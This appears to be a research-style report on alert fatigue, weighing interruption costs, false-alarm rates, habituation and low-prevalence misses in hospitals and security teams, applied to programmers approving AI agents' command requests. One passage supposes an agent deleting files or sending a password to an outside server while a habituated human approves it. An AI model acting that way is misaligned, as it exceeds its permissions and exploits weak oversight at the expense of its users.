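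In all these experiments the researchers knew the task in advance and chose when to interrupt. Software on an ordinary computer has to recognise a breakpoint from what a person is doing. For *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks* (2007), Iqbal and Bailey recorded six people writing, editing images or programming on their own machines for at least an hour each. They had 24 observers mark breakpoints in the videos, then trained statistical models to find them from signs such as switches between windows. The models worked reasonably well. In a follow-up with new tasks, *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007), the models still detected breakpoints but were worse than expected at telling coarse ones from fine ones. Holding notifications until a breakpoint nevertheless made people less frustrated.

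The drawback of waiting for a breakpoint is the delay. In the recordings, fine breakpoints were 114 seconds apart on average. Getting from a fine breakpoint to a medium one took an average of 179 seconds, and getting to a coarse one took 434 seconds. The times varied so much that some waits would be far longer. A seven-minute delay is usually acceptable for an email, but it would leave a paused agent idle for that time.

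### What happens after an alert in an office

Laboratory participants go straight back to the task after an interruption because the experimenter has given them nothing else to do, but office workers can turn to other things. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer use of 27 colleagues at Microsoft for two weeks, a total of 2,267 hours. Each person received about four email alerts and three instant-messaging alerts an hour, although some of the instant-messaging alerts only announced that a contact had signed in.

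People switched to the alerting program within 15 seconds for 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant-messaging alerts. After an email alert, they took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any of the programs they had left. Those who had switched at once then spent another 16 and a half minutes moving among windows before fully resuming the original work. For instant messages, the figures were 8 and 11 minutes. The totals, 26 minutes for email and 19 for instant messages, are close to Gloria Mark's 23 minutes and, like that figure, include plenty of other activity. After 27% of alerts, people took more than two hours to return to the window they had just been using.

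This is a bigger problem for the simple total than any change in the resumption lag. In the illustrative hour, each of the ten requests took 20 seconds, not counting errors. If one of them led to a ten-minute detour through email, that detour would take three times as long as all the handling and resuming combined.

Iqbal and Horvitz could not show that the alerts caused all this. They counted any switch within 15 seconds as a response to the alert, but some people may have been about to check their email anyway, and the study had no comparison group without alerts. The diversions lasted about as long when people waited several minutes before responding, which suggests that leaving the work mattered more than the alert. People took significantly longer to return to windows that were more than three-quarters hidden than to windows that were mostly visible, which fits the role of cues in the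 memory-for-goals model.

People also seem to look for breakpoints without any help from software, as when a programmer completes a sentence before answering the agent. When people delayed their response to an email alert, they finished 1.17 paragraphs a minute before switching, compared with 0.78 a minute in ordinary work.

The alert rates themselves are less useful now because Iqbal and Horvitz collected their logs before most office workers had smartphones or team chat, and long before programmers had AI agents asking for approval.

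### Unanswered alerts and self-interruption

An alert can do harm even if the person never responds to it. *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification* (Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert, 2015) found that calls and messages disrupted people's performance on a demanding attention task even though they did not pick up their phones. The effect was about as large as those seen in people who were using a phone. The paper attributes it to notifications prompting thoughts unrelated to the task. The simple total leaves out this harm because it counts interruptions and not distractions.

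The programmer may therefore be distracted even if they leave the permission box until the end of the paragraph, because they know that the agent has stopped and may wonder what it is asking for. Nobody in these experiments had a stalled agent waiting for them, so the size of the effect is a guess.

Turning alerts off would not remove every interruption, because people also interrupt themselves. Mark told Gallup that they do so about as often as others interrupt them. All 14 Microsoft employees Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed said they habitually opened their email whether or not an alert had arrived.

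Alerts may prevent some of this checking. In *Notifications and Awareness*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) recorded people's computer use for two weeks to see how they kept track of new email with and without notifications. According to Iqbal and Bailey's summary, people preferred to keep the notifications, despite the disruption, because otherwise they would have to keep checking for themselves. A programmer who silences an agent may likewise glance at its window every few minutes to see whether it has stopped, and each glance could make them lose track of what they were writing.

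## Why people stop responding to repeated alerts

The term "alert fatigue" describes the programmer approving the thirtieth request without reading it, but doesn't explain why this happens. People use the term for at least four different problems, and a change that fixes one may not help with the others.

One possibility is habituation, in which a response weakens through repetition. When a programmer sees a thirtieth alert box that looks just like the previous 29, they hardly take it in. If this is the cause, their attention depends on how often and how recently they have seen the box, even if every earlier alert was important. Their attention should partly recover after a break, or when the box looks different.

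The programmer may instead have learned to distrust the requests. They read the first 29 commands, found nothing wrong, and decided not to read the 30th. In that case, how carefully they read should depend on the share of alerts that turn out to matter. A night's sleep should make little difference, because they will still remember that the alerts were useless.

An overloaded programmer is willing to read the command but has a deadline and several other requests waiting. Even if the alerts are always right, the programmer will probably read less carefully as work piles up and more carefully again as soon as it eases.

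Finally, the programmer may read the command and still miss the danger because dangerous commands are so rare. More time to read it would not necessarily help. The programmer would probably catch a larger share of dangerous commands if they were more common.

### How many alerts point to a real problem

Distrust is sometimes justified. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how unreliable the alerts from a seemingly accurate system can be. Suppose an automated check examines every command an agent wants to run and alerts the programmer to suspicious ones. As before, *b* is the base rate, here the share of commands that are harmful. Let *s* be the share of harmful commands that the check flags, and let *a* be the share of harmless commands that it flags by mistake. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged command is harmful:

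P(harmful | flagged) = P(flagged | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flagged)

Harmful commands that the check flags make up *b* × *s* of all commands, and harmless ones that it flags make up (1 − *b*) × *a*. Together they account for every alert, so the positive predictive value (PPV) of the alerts is:

PPV = (*b* × *s*) / [*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *a*]

Suppose 1% of commands are harmful, and the check flags 95% of harmful commands and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 commands, 100 are harmful, and the check flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless commands. The programmer therefore gets 590 alerts, and about 16% of them are for harmful commands.

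Harmless commands are so numerous that a small error rate on them produces most of the alerts. Flagging every harmful command would raise the PPV (the share of alerts that are correct) only to 17%, while cutting the share of harmless commands flagged by mistake from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%. If only one command in 1,000 were harmful, the original check would have a PPV of less than 2%. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low PPV.

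If an agent asks about every command, *s* and *a* both equal 1 and the PPV equals the base rate. In this example, 99 of every 100 requests would be about harmless commands. An automatic check that approves routine commands raises the PPV of the remaining requests, as long as it lets few harmful commands through.

### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

If checking an alert costs *c* and catching a real problem saves *L*, then checking pays off on average when:

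PPV × *L* > *c*

If the whole interruption takes two minutes, a PPV of 16% makes checking worthwhile only for problems that would take more than about 12 minutes to fix. A programmer can therefore sensibly ignore alerts about files that would take five minutes to recreate, but not alerts about the customer database. Even with a PPV of 2%, a two-minute interruption is worthwhile to avoid damage that would take a week to repair.

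Ignoring alerts is also a mistake when some kinds are more reliable than others and the programmer can tell them apart. The average PPV could be 16% even if one kind of alert were nearly always right. Even unreliable alerts carry information. In the example, only five of the 9,410 unflagged commands are harmful, so a flagged command is about 300 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one.

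The number of alerts can be a problem in itself. At two minutes each, 590 alerts would take nearly 20 hours to check. If they all arrived in one working day, the programmer would have to skip most of them, even if every one was worth checking. This overload would happen however much the programmer trusted the alerts.

### Experiments with unreliable alarms

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to disregard alarms that are often false. Researchers credit the term to Breznitz (1984). In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

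Matching is a poor strategy when alarms all look alike, because if checking one is worthwhile, so is checking the rest. A programmer who checked a random 16% of the 590 alerts would find only about 15 of the 95 harmful commands. Occasional checks still have some value because they can reveal that the alarms have become more reliable.

Distrust can also slow people's responses, so Getty and colleagues studied how response time depends on a warning's positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are true. In other laboratory experiments, people ignored many alarms when no more than half were true, but far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was valid. The amount of other work they had also affected how they responded, so distrust and overload can act together.

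Alarms can also fail by not sounding when there is a problem. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished between compliance, acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance, assuming all is well when it doesn't. A programmer complies with an agent's requests by reading them properly, and relies on the agent by working undisturbed until it asks for something. Logically, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed problems should reduce only reliance.

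Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching for faults on a gauge designed to be hard to read. A fault occurred in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. Some students had no alarm, and the others had one of three kinds. The researchers told students with an imperfect alarm which kind of error to expect.

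| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Faults without an alarm | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds |

In a study by Dixon and colleagues, students whose alarm often sounded falsely detected faults more slowly and less accurately than students with no alarm. The students with false alarms still responded to 93% of true alarms, but they took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm. The researchers concluded that these students were checking the gauge before they answered. Even so, the students wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

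False alarms also reduced reliance. Even when no alarm had sounded, the same students controlled the joystick worse than those with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Missed faults reduced reliance but not compliance. Students whose alarm missed most faults responded every time it sounded, in 0.37 seconds on average. That alarm sounded in only a tenth of the trials, so rare alerts can get a prompt response if people know they are true.

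Distrust may not be the only reason for these results. The alarm prone to false alarms sounded 72 times and the one prone to misses sounded 8 times, so the groups differed in the number of alarms as well as in their reliability. Dixon and colleagues acknowledged that the extra sounds may have disrupted the joystick task. They also suggested that false alarms are so noticeable that people conclude the whole system is faulty, or that people look at the gauge in advance to prepare for the next alarm.

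A later experiment, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, supported the logical pattern. False alarms affected only compliance, and misses affected only reliance. Its statistical analysis suggested that false alarms reduced compliance by reducing trust. Across the experiments, false alarms made people less willing to act on an alarm, but the results differ on whether false alarms also make people uneasy when the alarm is silent. If they do, a programmer whose agent asks too many pointless questions may also check its window more often between questions.

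### Missing problems because they are rare

People can also miss problems even when no alarm is involved. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep finding nothing start to give up each search sooner.

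In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff thought people might be noticing the tools but answering too quickly. They had 20 people search 1,400 displays for tools and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. People without this option missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did. People with the option missed 4% and 10%, which was not a significant difference. They had missed 27% of the rare tools before making corrections, so most of those errors were slips they noticed almost immediately.

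A programmer who habitually chooses yes could easily make the same kind of slip, and might then have no way to stop the command. But slips don't fully explain the misses, because in three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed more of the rare targets even when they could correct their answers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues also tried making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs, and neither helped. Of seven approaches, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also led to more false alarms.

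The effect also occurs outside laboratory studies of students. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 breast-imaging specialists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the patients had cancer. The specialists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%.

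The specialists knew in the laboratory that they were in a study, so the two conditions differed in more than the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues argued that greater motivation could not explain the result, because specialists would surely try harder for patients they believed were real. All six specialists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were not too faint to see.

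Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. People do not generally become worse at telling targets from other objects. The average shift in how much evidence they wanted was large, at 1.8 standard deviations. However, smaller studies tended to find bigger effects, which may mean that some unimpressive results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also could not get the data for more than half of the comparisons that met their criteria.

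This caution is often sensible because, when hardly any commands are harmful, one that looks slightly odd is probably harmless. The rarity of harmful commands is also why most alerts in the worked example were false. Like ignoring alerts, this caution becomes a mistake when missing a problem does far more harm than a false alarm.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every search whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. Programmers seldom get such feedback on their approvals, so these experiments may overstate the effect on them. But the mammogram specialists did not learn immediately which cancers they had missed, and they still missed many more in the clinic.

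Some dangers are also rarer than others, and people may be more likely to miss the rarest ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of people playing an airport-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the published paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. By analogy, a programmer who has seen an AI agent delete files before might reliably catch it doing so again, but miss an unfamiliar command that sends a password to an outside server. However, the players were searching cluttered images, and a dangerous command may be harder to overlook in text that people read from start to finish.

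### Habituation to security warnings

Computer security warnings resemble approval requests. They appear while someone is trying to do something else, and the easiest way to continue is to click through them. Many researchers have attributed careless clicking to habituation, but Anderson, Vance and colleagues pointed out in *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016) that earlier studies had only inferred habituation or measured it indirectly. Careless clicking alone is weak evidence of habituation, since distrust and overload could also cause it.

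In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (2014), Anderson, Vance and their colleagues used brain scans to show that activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell sharply as people saw the same warnings again. It fell less for pictures of ordinary software. They concluded that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works, not a sign of carelessness. In a 2015 study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, they reported a dramatic drop after only the second exposure, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*. They also found that people habituated less to "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance.

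Those experiments could not show what happens over several days. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times each in the same form. They saw another 20 in four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggling motion or a zoom effect. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day, to separate habituation from general tiredness.

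People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on each image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Eye movements and brain activity both partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline, and the brain scans showed no significant recovery by the fifth day. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed, though it did not recover more overnight. Participants only had to rate how serious each warning was, so no warning ever proved false. This makes distrust an unlikely explanation for the decline, but the experiment measured attention, not decisions.

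In a three-week field experiment by Vance and colleagues, students chose three apps from an online store each weekday, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, a box listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers, who secretly ran the store, had told the students not to install any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

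The 102 students who took part for long enough saw fewer than five boxes a day on average. At the start, they refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, the rate fell to 55% among students whose boxes always looked the same and 76% among those whose boxes kept changing. Students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after a day or more without warnings, but this result was only just significant, and only on a one-sided test.

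So overload is an unlikely cause, since care can decline a great deal at only five warnings a day. Distrust is harder to rule out, because installing a forbidden app had no bad consequences and the students may have learned that the warnings did not matter. Vance and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but replied that it applied equally to both groups, and students whose warnings kept changing remained much more careful. The reply is convincing for the 21-point gap between the groups, but it doesn't explain why refusals also fell by 11 points among the students with changing warnings. Distrust, slower habituation or boredom with the study could have caused that fall.

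Habituation can be especially dangerous when a familiar dialog box contains something new. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. An agent's approval box is similar because its layout stays the same while the command changes each time.

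### Telling the explanations apart

A falling response rate fits several of these explanations, so researchers have to change one thing at a time and see whether people become more careful.

| Change | Explanation supported if care improves |
|---|---|
| New appearance, same alerts | Habituation |
| A day without alerts, same workload | Habituation |
| Fewer false alerts, same total number | Distrust or rarity |
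| Less other work, same alerts | Overload |

Keeping the workload the same during a break matters because a day off would also relieve an overloaded programmer. A new appearance is also an imperfect test, since people might take an unfamiliar box for a new system they have not yet learned to distrust. If so, the improvement should disappear once the new boxes prove as useless as the old ones.

Distrust and rarity are the hardest causes to separate. When an agent asks about every command, the positive predictive value (PPV) of its requests, meaning the share that involve a harmful command, equals the base rate of harmful commands. Making harmful commands more common would therefore increase both people's trust in the requests and their expectation of finding something wrong. Knowing whether people read the command would help separate the two. A programmer who approves a harmful command in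 half a second has probably not read it, which points to distrust, habituation or overload. One who reads it for ten seconds and still approves it may have missed the danger because harmful commands are so rare.

People who approve a dangerous command may also not have understood it. In that case they would have approved it as readily on the first request of the day as on the thirtieth, and fatigue would not be the cause. An overall detection rate, such as the 13.6% among Anthropic's paid testers, is therefore evidence of fatigue only if people catch more of the same dangers when they are fresh.

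## What happens in hospitals and security teams as alerts increase

Hospitals and computer security teams have counted alerts for years, so they are good places to check whether people respond worse as alerts increase. They have found that alerts are very common and that most lead to nothing. It is harder to show that the number of alerts makes people careless, because busy units have both more alerts and less time for each one. A nurse who takes ten minutes to answer an alarm may have stopped believing alarms, or may be with another patient whose alarm was real.

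### Monitor alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues found in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014) that bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco produced 2.56 million alarms in one month. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. PSNet's figure of 187 warnings per patient per day comes from these audible alarms and equals about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two such patients would hear one about every four minutes.

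Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Many of the true alarms needed no response either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. Some false alarms occurred because monitors missed heartbeats when the signal from one electrode was weak, even though other electrodes on the same patient picked up the beats clearly.

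Many alarms also stop before anyone could reach the bed. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). A nurse who waits briefly will usually find that the alarm has stopped, which gives the nurse a reason to wait next time.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded to them. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues measured responses in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015) by filming 40 children and their 36 nurses for 210 hours at a Philadelphia hospital. Half the sessions were in intensive care and half on a general ward. The researchers called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions,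 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ward were non-actionable.

The researchers then timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door after a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician in the room.

| Non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
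|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after 80 or more useless alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the slowest responses became much slower, but the typical response did not slow steadily. Each text message to the nurses' phones contained only the room number and the word "monitor", which gave them little help in telling alarms apart.

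Alert fatigue is only one possible explanation for these delays. The study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. The top group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms, which may have come from very few children. A nurse who has already checked on the same kicking baby five times also has good reason to take the sixth alarm less seriously.

The group's next study, which did adjust for such factors, weakens the case for fatigue. The researchers filmed 100 children and 38 nurses on one ward for 551 hours, and only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. However, nurses with a single patient typically responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for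 those with more than two. The study covered only a ward, so it doesn't show whether the steep rise in intensive care was real.

The nurses also seem to have been good at guessing which alarms mattered. They typically responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes. They were about twice as fast if an earlier alarm from the same child had needed intervention, and slower if family members were in the room, perhaps because a parent would call for help. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. That average covers 50 alarms at most, so it is weak evidence of how often nurses miss a serious one.

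Two of the results could still reflect a slow build-up of fatigue. Response times lengthened a little with each hour of a shift, and nurses with at least a year's experience took 8.8 minutes to respond, compared with 4.4 minutes for newer nurses. Experienced nurses may have heard too many false alarms, or they may be better at recognising which alarms can wait.

### Medication warnings

A doctor can dismiss a medication warning in a click or two, while a nurse has to walk to a bed to find out whether an alarm is real. Poly and colleagues found override rates of 46% to 96%, and recent rates are mostly at or above the top of that range. In two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Inpatient prescriptions there set off more than three alerts per medication.

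*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug-allergy warnings at a large Alabama hospital. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Most of the warnings were probably unnecessary, since in 70% of cases the patient had already received the same drug, often after the allergy entered their record. Only 9.7% of the warnings were about the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were about related drugs.

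But prescribers overrode warnings about drugs the patient had taken before about as often as the others (98.9% and 98.8%). Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5%. If they had been weighing each warning, a patient's earlier experience with the drug should have made more difference. Physicians told the researchers that they often expect these warnings and select a meaningless reason for the override. The override rate for all interrupting alerts at the hospital was lower, at 81.3%, so distrust of this kind of warning explains the pattern better than general exhaustion does.

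When doctors enter meaningless reasons for overriding alerts, researchers also have trouble judging whether the overrides were appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, reviewers relied partly on the doctor's stated reason, though they also checked patients' charts and published guidelines. The share of drug-interaction overrides that they considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. That range is so wide that differences in software and in reviewers' standards probably matter as much as differences in doctors' care.

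Some overrides put patients at risk. Reviewers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 158 of 496 drug-interaction overrides in primary care inappropriate, including 45 that could have caused a sharp fall in blood pressure. The doctors' most common reason for an override was that they would monitor the patient. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that looked at harm found more adverse drug events with inappropriate overrides. Some of the dismissed warnings were therefore right, but this does not show that doctors would have heeded them if there had been fewer alerts.

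A heavier workload does not always go with more overrides, either. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, emergency department doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. If the sickest patients leave doctors the least time to read, overload alone would have produced the opposite pattern. The doctors may have taken more care when the stakes were higher, or the alerts for very ill patients may have been more relevant.

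### Reminders in primary care

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners who used the same system at a network of health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. Comparing clinicians within one organisation is a better way to find out whether the number of alerts matters than comparing hospitals, which use different software and treat different patients. The records covered 430,803 visits, 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,203 warnings about allergies or drug interactions.

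A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. The reminders are more informative than the drug warnings, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the warnings, which left little room for that rate to fall.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. The first was "cognitive overload", which would lead clinicians to accept alerts less often if they had more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts. This explanation combines overload with distrust. The second was "desensitization", which is close to habituation. If it was the cause, clinicians would accept a new reminder less and less often after an initial peak.

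| Measure for each clinician | Reminders accepted by clinicians below the median | Reminders accepted by clinicians above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Illnesses per patient | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |

About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. After adjustment for the other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of acceptance, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats with a 10% lower chance. The association between patients' illnesses and acceptance narrowly lost statistical significance. The number of visits per year, the plainest measure of workload, had no significant effect.

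The 30% drop is relative, so it would take a clinician from accepting 20% of reminders to accepting 14%. That clinician would go from acting on an average of 0.6 reminders per visit when shown three to 0.56 when shown four, so the extra reminder would produce no extra care. But clinicians may have time to act on only a limited number of things in each visit, in which case more reminders would lower the acceptance rate without making anyone less attentive.

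Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time seldom changed their minds when it was repeated, overriding 88% of the repeats. Those who accepted it the first time still overrode 52% of the repeats, perhaps because they had already dealt with the matter.

To test for desensitization, the researchers tracked monthly acceptance of six new reminders among 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one reminder, which was about flu vaccination for patients over 65. The researchers thought that patients who came later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

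The results suggest that clinicians ignore alerts because they distrust uninformative ones and have too much to consider in one visit. Seeing more patients does not seem to be enough on its own to make them ignore alerts. The evidence against habituation is weaker, because these clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year before the test began and may have become habituated to reminders in general by then. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

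Even the link with the number of reminders may not be causal, because the researchers compared clinicians' averages and did not assign anyone more or fewer reminders. Clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders and have more to do in each visit, and a count of illnesses captures only part of that difference. Ignoring reminders may also lead to more of them, including more repeats, because a reminder about an overdue vaccination, for example, presumably comes back until someone acts on it.

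Clinicians' chance of accepting a reminder nearly doubled with each additional drug warning they received per visit. Overload would be expected to lower acceptance, and Ancker and colleagues suggested that an unmeasured difference between patients explained the increase. A similar difference could have exaggerated or hidden part of the main result.

The timing of the reminders may also have mattered, because they usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts at that moment because they had opened the record for another purpose. A clinician might therefore dismiss such an alert even if it were the only one that day.

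### Sepsis predictions

Medication warnings usually follow fixed rules, but hospitals also use statistical models to predict which patients will become seriously ill. One model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers published a critical evaluation in 2021. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites their findings that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients and that only 12% of its alerts were right, or about eight alerts for each true case.

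Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model would catch 60% of the cases in the analysis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the same version on 31,951 visits to three Boston-area hospitals, where it ran without clinicians seeing its predictions (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

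| Test | What the researchers counted | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Wong and colleagues | Patients flagged | 7–14% | 7–14 |
| Version 2, Wong and colleagues | Patients flagged | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Version 2, Wong and colleagues | High scores, with sepsis within 12 hours | 3–5% | 21–35 |
| Version 2, Tuttle and colleagues | Patients flagged | 14.5% | 7 |
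| Version 2, Tuttle and colleagues | High scores, with sepsis within 8 hours | 4% | 25 |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, but most of its alerts are still false. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so researchers can count either patients or scores, and the measured share of false alerts depends on which they choose. If they count patients, they measure how often a flagged patient goes on to develop sepsis at any point in their stay. Counting scores instead tells them how often a high score means that sepsis is coming soon, which is closer to what a doctor needs to know when an alert appears.

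The base rate matters here too, as Bayes' rule predicts. At the Cleveland health system, the model wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 12% at the Oregon one. Yet a smaller share of its alerts were right in Cleveland (20%, versus 26% in Oregon), because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

Hospitals can mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones would still be false. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting also made the model worse at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. They suggested that an early false alert often silenced a later correct one. They tested Epic's general version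 of the model, but the four health systems had each tuned it to their own patients, which might reduce this loss of accuracy.

Alerts that are mostly wrong could still be worthwhile if the correct ones led to earlier treatment. If a clinician spent five minutes on each alert, finding one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours would take roughly two to three hours. That time could be justified, since between 7% and 12% of the sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital. When the model was right, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. But clinicians could see the alerts, so some of those orders may have been responses to them.

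Wong and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether patients got treatment sooner or were less likely to die. The heavy load of false alerts is a likely cause of fatigue, but neither study showed that fatigue occurred, because neither tested whether clinicians became less responsive as sepsis alerts accumulated.

### Security teams

Staff in security operations centres watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack, and they can receive far more alerts than staff in any hospital. Slides by Yang (2024) describe a US supercomputing centre where a network monitoring program raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or about 23 million a year. The centre had 227 reports of real attacks between 2002 and 2022, or about 11 a year. That is roughly two million alerts for each reported attack, though the ratio is crude, partly because a single attack can set off many alerts. Nobody could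 read 63,000 alerts a day, so analysts' workload depends on how software filters and groups them first.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four did not. These figures reflect practitioners' opinions rather than measured rates, and the sample may not be typical because the researchers recruited people through senior managers.

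In the interviews, analysts attributed most of their false positives to "benign triggers", where the tool has correctly detected something that the organisation has chosen to allow, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. They distinguished these from false alarms, where nothing relevant has happened.

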